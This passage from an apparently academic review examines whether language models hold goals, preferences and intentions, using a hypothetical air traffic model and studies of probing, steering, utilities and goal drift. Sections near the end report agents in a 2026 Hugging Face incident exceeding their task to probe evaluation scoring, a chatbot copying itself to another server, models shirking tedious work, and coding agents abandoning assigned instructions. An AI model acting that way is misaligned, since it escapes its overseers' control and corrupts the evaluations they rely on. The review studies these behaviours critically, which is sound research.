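| Estimate the distance to the goal | 3.2 steps out on average | 2.7 steps out on average |
| Predict the next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |

Random guessing would predict the next move correctly 25% of the time. Before reasoning, the probe got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by chance. After reasoning, it was better at predicting up to four moves but worse at longer sequences, and the cell probe was worse at finding both the agent and the goal. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the grid towards the next action. Some of the improvement could have a simpler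 cause, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning and the probe may be picking up a decision already in the text.

They also checked whether the model's wrong moves were right on the map that the probe had read from its activations. If that map puts the goal too far to the left, for instance, a move to the left may be wrong on the real grid but right on the map. On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

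That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Across grid sizes, an average of 82.5% of the model's moves were correct according to the map, compared with about 87% according to the real grid, so the map predicted the model's moves less well than the grid did. The model also has only four possible moves, and two of them are often equally good, so some mistakes will look sensible by chance even on a bad map.

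The interventions gave no clear support for a separate goal state. Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer did change the move when they belonged to the grid symbols or to the token just before the answer. But replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid. The researchers say they have not yet established a causal link between the representations they found and the model's behaviour.

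Testing one model on small grids can show that a language model can internally represent a rough map and some information about its upcoming moves, but not how common this is. The grids in the main experiments were also fully visible. When the researchers hid parts of the grids, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps and headed into known dead ends, as did the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking. The main experiments therefore provide little evidence about how a model pursues a goal it can't see, which an air traffic model would have to do if a flight disappeared from its display.

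A more basic limit is that the probes found the location of the goal square, not the goal of reaching it. A model told to avoid the square marked G would also need to represent where that square was.

### Finding the attitude as well as the content

The difference between representing something and aiming at it is central to the research programme Chalmers (2025) proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", so finding the active concepts is not enough to identify the proposition. Even if we know the proposition, we still do not know the model's attitude to it. The air traffic model might represent two flights colliding because it predicts a collision, is aiming for one, or is supposing one to work out how to avoid it.

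Chalmers wants researchers to recover both the proposition and the attitude. His long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a system records all of an AI's most relevant attitudes over time. For the air traffic model, part of such a record might look like this:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | All flights stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart |
| Belief | Two flights will pass 1.4 nautical miles apart at the same height |
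| Supposition | The northbound flight descends to 34,000 feet |
| Belief | If it does, the conflict will disappear |

The supervisor would learn much more from this than from a list of tool calls. It still wouldn't settle her argument with the engineer, because Chalmers uses "goal" broadly enough to include a thermostat's aim of reaching 70 degrees. He does this so that researchers can study an AI's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

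He also distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those that are usually inactive. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the usually inactive ones in the weights. The air traffic model's assigned goal of keeping aircraft apart would be active while it works. A trained disposition to protect life might be inactive while the same model plans a wedding, so a record of its activations during that task could miss the disposition.

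Chalmers notes that researchers have paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge. This may be partly because beliefs are easier to check. Researchers can, for example, label a situation by whether two flights are converging, but they have no independent record of what the model wants.

### Changing which tool the model calls

Several experiments in 2026 altered activations in models that use tools. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, tried to switch a model from one tool to another. For each tool, they took two or three requests that called for it and averaged the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. To move the model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the difference between the two averages to its activations on a new request:

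$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_b - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_a)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_a$ and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_b$ are the averages for the two tools, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, and the model generates the rest of its response as usual.

They tested eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights on a list of 15 tools, which gives 210 ways to switch from one tool to another. The change produced a call to the intended tool in 56% to 78% of these cases, depending on the model. Without it, the models chose that tool at most 1% of the time. Adding random numbers of the same overall size instead switched the tool in no more than three of the 210 cases.

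A change at the last layer might work only by making the name of the intended tool more probable. Wu and colleagues therefore compared their method with one designed only to raise the name's score. The simpler method did at least as well at the last layer, but in the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, their own method switched more calls to the intended tool. So these models had at least partly selected a tool before the layers that produce its name.

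The method was much less precise with similar tools. It never switched the call between `send_email` and `send_message`. On a set of real services, it usually moved the call to the right subject area, such as finance, but reached the intended service at most about a third of the time.

Reading the tool choice from the model's activations was weak evidence that the activations matter, as it would be for an assigned goal. A separate program that saw only the user's request could identify the right tool about as well. The intervention shows that the activations do affect the choice.

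Wu and colleagues changed the choice of tool, which is different from changing the goal. When a user asked about the weather in Tokyo and the researchers switched one model from its weather tool to its search tool, the model searched for "weather in Tokyo", which served the same request. When they switched it to the music tool for a request to translate "hello" into French, it asked for a song called "hello", which did not help with the translation. If they had altered a state that represented the goal, we would expect the model to pursue a new goal and choose tools suited to it. The model may not even need a goal to produce a fitting search query, because the models adapted their tool arguments in a similar way when the researchers only supplied the new tool's name.

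Other researchers have changed whether a model calls a tool at all. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares a model's activations on 300 pairs of prompts, one meant for carrying out a task and the other for analysing it. Adding the average difference to the activations made the model call tools on the analysis prompts, and subtracting it suppressed calls on the execution prompts. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), a similar intervention on five models raised the share of responses with a tool call from almost none to almost all, and the models still mostly chose tools that suited the task.

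*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) reports interventions that could make two models call tools they needed but had not used, or stop them from making unnecessary calls. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) found effective interventions in five more models, but the changes that worked did not match any clean linear pattern in the activations, so it is harder to say what the altered state represents.

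These results suggest that models have an adjustable readiness to call tools. If researchers increased it in the air traffic model, the model might make calls even when there were no aircraft. This readiness helps cause the model's behaviour, but it isn't directed at keeping aircraft apart.

Altering something like a belief can also change a decision. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening the representation of a belief the model had not acted on moved its final decision in the expected direction more often than chance. A change like this could stop the air traffic model from sending an instruction even if its goal stayed the same.

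Some attempts to steer a model's actions have failed. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers could read from a model's activations how firmly it was settling on an action. But when they tried to push it towards a particular action, they succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random change. They changed only certain layers and directions, and had no intervention known to work on this model for comparison, so they may have missed the states that matter. Still, the result matches the failed single-layer changes in the grid study, and it shows that researchers can read a state from a model's activations without being able to control its actions.

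### What would count as changing a goal?

None of these interventions changes a model's goal while leaving its information about the situation intact. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) observes that the steering studies it surveys mostly switch a behaviour on or off, or swap one tool for another. A goal should be evident in the model's behaviour over many steps and across many different tools.

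A better experiment would use the air traffic case. Researchers could subtract the model's average activations under the separation instruction from those under the formation instruction, then add the result to a run where the written instruction is still to keep aircraft apart. If this alters the model's goal, the model should start using the same tools to bring aircraft together. When a pilot refuses a turn, the model should find another way to close the gap. It should still report the aircraft's positions correctly, because a model that confused 2 miles with 20 might bring them together by mistake.

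The change should work with instructions that are worded differently and with tools that weren't used to calculate it. Otherwise it may have altered only the model's response to a particular phrase. If it works in all these cases, that would show that the model represents an assigned goal, but the engineer could still say that the goal belonged to the operators.

### Representing the world and acting on it

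Goldstein and Levinstein are surer that language models represent the world than that they have stable dispositions to act. For representation, they consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed, and argue that language models meet all of them:

- **The state carries information about the world.** Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations.
- **The state affects behaviour.** Changing the represented board changes the moves that the model predicts.
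- **The state supports sensible reasoning.** Othello-GPT can predict legal moves on boards that no real game could produce.
- **The structure of the states matches the structure of the world.** In one Llama model, the activations for place names have an arrangement that closely resembles a map.
- **A process of selection produced the state.** Training favours internal states that help the model to predict text.

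A desire also needs a disposition to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who held that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model could represent every aircraft perfectly and, like a radar display, have no disposition to keep them apart. The disposition alone isn't enough for a representationalist either, because the thousands of separate tendencies described at the start of this section could produce it without any state that represents the goal.

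Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of such dispositions in games. One version of ChatGPT made more generous offers of money after it had played the person receiving the offer. They consider agents that write software stronger evidence. These agents break a large task into parts, test their code and try again when something fails, behavior that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs, desires and plans.

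But they also see reasons for doubt. Users set these agents' goals, each session usually starts without memory of earlier ones, and training may have given the agents a mix of competing tendencies rather than coherent desires. They think instability may be the most serious problem, because a small change to a prompt can greatly alter what a model does.

Their verdict fits the evidence on tool use. An agent that looks for another tool after an error has more of the required disposition than a chatbot that only describes what it would do. But in Zhu and colleagues' test, Claude's disposition to recover from a temporary error depended heavily on whether the prompt warned it about failures. The air traffic model could have a real disposition to keep aircraft apart during one run, but several successful runs under a single prompt wouldn't show how stable that disposition was.

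Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier than interpretationists will, because researchers have "perfect internal access" to language models. Researchers can copy every activation, which nobody can do with a human brain. But they can't tell from the activations alone which ones represent a goal.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think philosophers and AI researchers put too much trust in access to a model's internals. In a draft from May 2026, *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they argue that current methods are too fragile to identify beliefs and desires without careful study of what a model does in different settings.

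They give the example of the difference between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as true in order to act. A human controller might doubt a pilot's report that he has the other aircraft in sight but accept it because she has to decide quickly. She might well give the same instruction if she believed the report. A probe that found "the pilot can see the other aircraft" in the air traffic model's activations would not distinguish the two states either. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes, because belief should depend on the evidence, whereas acceptance also depends on how bad a mistake would be.

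A probe can also detect a different property from the one researchers intended. Friedman and Duede discuss probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, but failed on negated statements. Later probes have done better, but researchers still find it hard to rule out that they detect something close to truth, such as what most experts believe. A probe for the goal of separation could similarly detect cautious language or the presence of a conflict instead.

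For desire, Friedman and Duede list features from a broader theory they take from Cappelen and Dever. Someone who wants something is typically disposed to bring it about, to notice information that bears on it, and to attend to reasons for having it. A single activation is unlikely to reveal all of this. Researchers might learn more by giving the air traffic model a long weather report with one line about a failed transponder, and checking whether the model picks out that line and acts on it.

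They support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings through electric fields, and researchers studied their responses by applying signals to the whole body. The researchers learned that prey produces much more localised signals only after watching the fish hunt. Using localised signals, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Similarly, researchers who examine a language model without knowing how it behaves may test the wrong inputs and look for the wrong states.

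Friedman and Duede recommend varying a model's training, instructions, prompts, tools and conversation history, and they count tool calls as behaviour worth studying. They doubt that internal methods will provide the largest part of the explanation, though they don't reject them. Chalmers's programme also interprets behaviour alongside mechanisms, so they disagree with him mainly about where to start and how much to expect from studying activations.

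Behaviour alone can also leave a model's goal unclear. When the air traffic model ignores a flight whose transponder has failed, researchers can't tell from the log whether the model has lost track of the flight or aims only to clear its list of conflicts. The second explanation becomes more likely if a probe shows that the model still represents the flight as dangerously close, and strengthening that representation doesn't make the model issue an instruction. But researchers would know to check this only because someone had first tested the model with a failed transponder.

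## Are the goals stable enough to be the system's own?

The engineer claims that the goal of keeping aircraft separated belongs to the operators. To rebut this, the supervisor would have to find something in the air traffic model that remains after the operators remove their instruction.

An assigned goal is a sentence in the context, so a new prompt replaces it. A trained disposition is in the weights, which a prompt doesn't alter, so it should show up under many different prompts. The two could produce identical tool calls for months. They come apart when someone changes the instruction:

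| What the operators do | If the model has only the assigned goal | If training also left a disposition to protect life |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for close formation | It brings the aircraft together | It asks whether the crews have agreed, or refuses |
| Delete every mention of separation but keep the tools | It ignores converging flights | It warns someone about them |
| Use the same model to plan a wedding | It plans the wedding | It also points out that a gas heater is unsafe in a closed tent |

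Even a model that behaved as in the middle column might have one lasting aim, which is to follow instructions.

### How much stability does ownership require?

A want can be someone's own without lasting long. Someone who wants a sandwich at noon and has forgotten about it by one o'clock still wanted the sandwich. Nor does lasting a long time make a want someone's own. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug and wishes he didn't. The craving may never leave him, but Frankfurt thought it moved him like a force other than his own.

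A more useful question is what makes a want change. The controller stops wanting the sandwich when she has eaten, or when she hears that the ham is off. A colleague rewriting a memo wouldn't make her stop. If anyone can reverse a want by editing one sentence, the want seems to belong to whoever edits the sentence.

But people's wants also shift with wording that should make no difference, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. It would therefore be unfair to demand perfect consistency from a model.

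### Sharing money and looking for a job

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights on tasks that economists use to study preferences. In the dictator game, one player decides what share of a pot of money to offer another. In the paper's version, the first player keeps everything if the other refuses, so someone who cares only about money should offer nothing.

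Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. For some of them, though, the offer depended heavily on the role the prompt gave them. These are the approximate offers implied by Cook and colleagues' estimates, as percentages of the pot:

| Model | Advising Player A | Taking part directly | Playing the role of Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
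| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some of this variation makes sense, since a human adviser might tell a client to keep the money and still share her own. It is harder to explain why Mistral offers 29% as a participant but 51% when playing the role of one.

Cook and colleagues also estimated how much each model seemed to dislike unequal outcomes. For an offer $p$ of up to half the pot, they gave the offer a value of

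$$v(p) = (1-p) - \alpha(1-2p)$$

The first term is the share the player keeps. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for keeping more than the other player gets. Keeping everything is worth $1-\alpha$ and an equal split is worth 0.5, so the equal split is better whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5. The estimated $\alpha$ is about 1.5 for Phi 4 and 3.7 for OLMo 2, compared with about 0.4 for people.

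Despite these apparently strong preferences, offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero when the researchers presented the same game, with the same payoffs, as a currency trader's decision about a discount. The models may still have had a stable preference for fairness. People also give less when they are more distant from the recipient, and a discount for a bank is not much like a gift.

Some models' explanations suggest that they were repeating research in their training data. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game a refusal costs the first player nothing. Disguising the game may have removed the cue that led the models to draw on that research.

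Changing the character a model played made less difference than changing the game. Cook and colleagues had the models answer as 60 fictional people with different jobs, ages and educations. The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the six other models they tested this way. One model, playing an accountant, offered 45% and gave reasons an accountant might give. If a model's preference stays the same across roles while its reasons change, that is some evidence of a trained disposition.

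The researchers also shifted the offers by altering the model's activations, using the difference between its activations on prompts that called it "fair" and prompts that called it "rationally optimizing". They had calculated this difference from the currency version, but it changed offers in the original game as well. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers when they applied the change at extreme strength. This comes closer to altering a preference than switching a tool call does, because the effect carried over to a differently worded task. But it changed only one number in one reply, which is far less than changing a goal pursued over many steps.

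Preferences were much less orderly in a job-search task. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one wage offer, and accepting an offer is permanent. Cook and colleagues used the lowest wage a model would accept to estimate its patience, meaning how much a dollar tomorrow was worth to it today. The average estimates generally fell between 20 and 80 cents. Even at 80 cents, a dollar ten days away would be worth only about 11 cents today.

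The estimates for a single model and prompt typically had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3, so they hardly describe a settled trait. The job version gave an estimate 0.46 higher than the version about selling an asset for Mistral Small 3.1, but 0.38 lower for Phi 4. Altering activations changed Phi 4's patience but not Gemma 3's.

Cook and colleagues conclude that language models don't want anything in the way that humans do, and mention that the models aren't sentient. The lack of sentience settles the matter only for someone who thinks wanting requires feeling. Their results are mixed on whether the goals are stable enough to be the models' own. Several models lean towards equal splits across many prompts, but there is little sign of a stable attitude to waiting.

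### Inferring utilities from pairs of choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as models grow. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked which they would prefer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options.

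They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce the choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1.5 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the first outcome about 84% of the time.

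If a model prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak, utilities can't fit its choices, because none of the three can have the highest utility. Random answers would produce a circle like this in a quarter of all groups of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found circles in fewer than 1% of groups for the largest models. The utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models', and in GPT-4o they stayed similar when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or put long software logs before the questions.

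Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They derived this rate by fitting curves to many separate choices, and they note that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

One critic reran the experiment with a reworded question and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. A co-author replied that the two wordings described different states of the world, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. He added that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to one to one. If so, the original rates look more like snap judgements than settled values. We usually treat what people think on reflection as a better guide to what they want than their snap judgements.

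Averaging over the two orders also hides some instability. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and would be scored as indifferent between them. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove a bias, but the supervisor would want to know if the air traffic model's choice of which flight to turn depended on which one the prompt listed first.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject. It recommends using them to diagnose how a trained system behaves, not as evidence of a stable utility function. *Mind the Gap* (2026) objects that Mazeika and colleagues rely on what models say they prefer, which often differs from what the models do.

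### Choosing work and doing it

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) responded to that problem by making models carry out the tasks they chose. Twenty models chose between two questions to answer, two professional jobs to start, or a shorter and a longer version of the same exercise. As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones.

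The models tended to choose tasks that involved explaining concepts or solving technical problems, and to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. They were more likely to choose a shorter version of a tedious exercise, such as putting words in alphabetical order, than of a creative one. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimates imply that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

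Nearly every model's favourite questions were those the researchers had designed to match what models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", but the models may simply be choosing questions whose answers they are already likely to produce.

Nobody assigned these preferences in the prompt, and they recur across models and tasks, so they are good candidates for trained dispositions. In air traffic control, for example, a model that tends to avoid tedious work might project the paths of only 40 flights when it should have projected 80, regardless of the operators' instructions.

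A system may have a preference without being motivated by it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, measured this gap, which *Do LLMs Have Desires?* also reports. The utilities they estimated for seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But when a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's writing won a competition, judges preferred work done for a highly ranked outcome over work done for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time (chance would give 50%).

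Judges preferred the models' work 76.8% of the time when the models were urged to try harder. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, judges preferred the models' work over work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

Preferences may still guide action. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty describe the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences do. For the air traffic model, a record of which risks it accepts should be a better guide to its later actions than its answers to a safety questionnaire.

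### Keeping an assigned goal over a long run

An agent could also move away from an assigned goal while the instruction is still in its context, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) found some drift in every agent tested, and linked it to a growing tendency to copy patterns in the text as the context became longer.

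Newer models drift less from their assigned goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues had models run a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while staff and others sent messages pressing them to reduce emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal apart from minor fluctuations.

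The newer models were less steady when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps, with its record of drifting in their context. Several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. The air traffic model might similarly keep aircraft apart all day by itself, but repeat a weaker model's mistakes when given its log from the previous shift.

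Menon and colleagues also edited the instruction halfway through, after 15 steps, changing the goal from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched reliably when it reasoned first, but without reasoning it kept maximising profit, as did Qwen3-235B.

The fact that some models didn't switch doesn't show that they had made the goal their own. Their weights were the same before and after the edit, and only their context had changed, by gaining 15 steps of text about making money. Stability can come from this record of past actions as well as from a disposition in the weights. The researchers could test which one was responsible by deleting the record and checking whether the models still pursued profit.

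A model can also stop before it has finished. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from software projects. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100.

Much of what looks like weak commitment may be poor record-keeping. In a related set of tests with targets from 10 to 100, two agents built on GPT-5.4 succeeded 17% and 31% of the time. When a separate program tracked what they had already searched and submitted, and stopped them from finishing early, they succeeded 78% and 69% of the time. Preventing an early finish helped much less without the record. A controller checking 100 flights without a list might also lose count, however much she wanted to check them all.

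### When an instruction conflicts with a trained value

A sharper test of whether a model's goals are its own is to instruct it to act against something it may have learned to value. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, did this with three models that write software. In some runs, for example, they told the model to put efficiency ahead of security, and in others they told it the reverse. In half of the experiments, the code contained comments with arguments against whichever instruction the model had.

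GPT-5 mini at first followed the instruction to favour efficiency, but under pressure from comments about security it broke the instruction increasingly often, and by the ninth of 12 requests it did so in every run. When instructed to favour security instead, it kept doing so despite comments about efficiency. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were similarly lopsided in favour of privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 leaned the other way and gave up privacy when comments argued for more useful data.

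This is better evidence for a trained disposition than steady obedience would be, because the models departed from their assigned goal in a consistent direction. It isn't conclusive, because some comments claimed to come from security reviewers or cited legal requirements, and an agent might have treated them as newer instructions from someone with more authority. Running the test in both directions helps only if the arguments on each side were equally persuasive.

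The supervisor could adapt the test. In some runs, she would tell the air traffic model to let flights pass 3 miles apart to save fuel, and she would add pilots' complaints about safety to the log. In others, she would tell it to keep flights 5 miles apart and add complaints about fuel. If the model changed its behaviour only after the safety complaints, across many wordings and when both kinds of complaint were equally forceful, the engineer would find it harder to say that all its concern for separation came from the operators.

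### Drives that miss their target

An AI system could have such a disposition without anyone having chosen it. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a supplement to their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training can produce drives that differ from what the developers intended. Soares claims that long, difficult tasks require persistence, so he and Yudkowsky expect AIs to become more driven as companies train them to do harder things.

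Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and it could in principle have given them a single desire for descendants, with everything else as a means. Instead, people ended up wanting hot meals, sharper axes and popular friends for their own sake. These wants helped them to reproduce even though they weren't about reproduction. Once people became clever enough to invent birth control, they could satisfy many of these wants without reproducing. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar divergence in AIs whose drives only roughly match what their developers rewarded.

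The comparison has a serious weakness. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, and nobody could give them new goals in writing. Developers train a language model on a huge variety of tasks and state the goal of each one in the text. A model with a fixed drive to keep aircraft apart would score poorly whenever the task was to bring them together. Such training should favour a general tendency to pursue whatever goal the text contains, which would make the model persistent without giving it a favourite outcome.

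Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this general tendency might differ from the one the developers intended. A disposition to do what the operators mean and a disposition to do whatever will score well lead to the same behaviour as long as the scoring is accurate, so training that rewards the score can't distinguish between them.

The evidence so far supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Wang and colleagues found that models dislike tedium and unwelcome truths, and these preferences are hard to explain as something developers intended. But they appeared when researchers offered models a choice, and nobody showed the models overcoming obstacles to satisfy them. Persistence is easiest to find where someone has assigned the goal. The worrying case that Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires a disposition that developers didn't intend and that also persists through obstacles.

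Boudry doubts that such a drive would belong to a single entity. He cites Séb Krier of Google, who objects to the assumption that advanced AI must be a unified entity with its own drives, and Eric Drexler, who points out that one product may use dozens of models for brief, separate jobs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answered Krier that people inside AI companies talk about models' motivations because doing so helps them predict what the models will do. That is a good reason to attribute goals to a system while it works, but it doesn't show that the goals persist after the job ends.

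### Reading motives into striking incidents

Much of the public evidence that AIs have goals of their own comes from individual stories, such as one about a chatbot that copied itself to another server. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on such behaviour with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, admirers thought she had made up a name for it, but she could equally have been signing about the water and then about the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs followed prompts from his trainers.

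Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of AI scheming, including too much reliance on anecdotes, too few control conditions and a readiness to describe behaviour in terms of human motives. They don't claim that AIs could never scheme. Their warning applies well to the case of the chatbot that copied itself, where a control condition would have left out the instruction to pursue one goal at all costs.

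The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is harder to dismiss, because the agents took real actions that went far beyond their task. But METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them, and less to steal its answers, so it is unclear whose goal they were pursuing.

The simpler explanation is that they pursued an assigned goal too far, and found out about the scoring in order to do well. An employee who breaks into her manager's office to read the bonus criteria does something nobody asked her to do, but she may want only the bonus.

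Alternatively, training may have left the agents with a lasting interest in how they are scored. Since reinforcement learning rewards high scores, this interest could have helped them in training even though no developer wanted it. It would then be the kind of drive that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and it would more plausibly be the system's own than the evaluation's task was.

A single incident can't show which of these explanations is right. Evaluators could give the same agents similar tasks in a secure simulation, with instructions that either fully explained the scoring or said the tasks wouldn't be scored. Agents that had investigated the scorer only to complete the task should then stop. If they kept investigating it across many unrelated tasks, even when this made their work worse, a trained disposition would be the better explanation.

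## Can an AI intend an outcome, and not merely foresee it?

A human controller who tells the northbound flight to descend intends to separate the two aircraft. She foresees that the jet will burn more fuel at the lower altitude, but she doesn't intend that. This is true even if she cares about separation only because it is her job. So the air traffic model might also intend to keep these two flights apart, even if the engineer is right that it has no lasting aim of its own.

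According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intention takes three forms: intending to do something in the future, the intention with which someone acts, and acting intentionally. The controller might intend to send the flight back up in ten minutes. She orders the descent with the intention of separating the aircraft, and she speaks to the pilot intentionally. Philosophers hope to explain all three together, but most of the evidence about AI systems bears on only one of the first two.

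### Settling on a plan

In an influential account, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions for the future as parts of incomplete plans that guide later reasoning. Suppose the controller decides to lower the northbound flight now and return it to 35,000 feet in ten minutes. Her decision settles what to do, although she also had reasons to turn the flight instead. It persists, so she doesn't weigh the descent again at every sweep of the radar, but she will reconsider if the pilot reports severe turbulence. It also shapes her other plans. She has to find a gap in the traffic for the climb, and she won't offer 34,000 feet to a conflicting flight in the meantime.

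People need such intentions because they have limited time to think and must coordinate with others. A controller who reconsidered every decision could not keep up during a busy hour. Bratman adds, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, that we often stick to a plan out of habit, without deciding not to reconsider it.

In the 1990s, AI researchers built software on this model. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes programs that keep separate records of beliefs, desires and intentions, with air traffic as the main example. If a program recalculates the best landing sequence at every step, the wind may change before it finishes. But if it carries out its first choice to the end, it may continue long after a change has made that choice useless. The paper's solution is to store the chosen course of action as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes.

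Programs can be more or less firmly committed to a stored intention. Suppose a program intends to land a flight at 19:00, and a change in the wind makes this impossible. A "blindly committed" program rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its plan. A "single-minded" one accepts the new belief and drops the plan. An "open-minded" one would also drop the plan if its desires changed, for example because another flight now had priority.

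Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system was being tested at Sydney airport when they wrote about it. *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)* describes a prototype that found the landing order with the least total delay, advised human controllers how to achieve it, and alerted them when aircraft deviated from it. Lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone describe an air traffic application with 70 to 80 agents running at a time, including one for each aircraft. It kept to a schedule until the schedule was complete or impossible.

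A stored plan of this kind, which engineers can look up, does what Bratman says intentions do, at least within a narrow domain. It fixes one landing order, stays in place until there is a reason to change it, and determines what advice the controllers receive. Labelling part of a program "intentions" doesn't prove that the program has them, just as naming a function `DESIRE` doesn't prove that it has desires.

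### A plan in the text

The air traffic model has no separate record of its intentions. It computes each token from the whole context, which is close to reconsidering at every step. If it writes that it will return the northbound flight to 35,000 feet in ten minutes, the plan remains as text, but nothing in the software makes the model follow it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, didn't follow its own written advice in the block-stacking study.

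Asking the model what it intends would not settle whether it intends an outcome or only foresees it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* points out that conversation alone can't distinguish real introspection from a plausible invention. In that study, researchers inserted representations of known concepts into models' activations, and the models could sometimes notice and name them. This shows that models have some access to their internal states, but it doesn't show that their reports of their plans are reliable.

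The operators would learn more by editing the plan. If they changed "ten minutes" to "twenty minutes" and the model then waited twenty minutes to send the flight back up, the written plan would be controlling its actions. If the model still sent the flight up after ten minutes, something other than the written plan would be controlling them.

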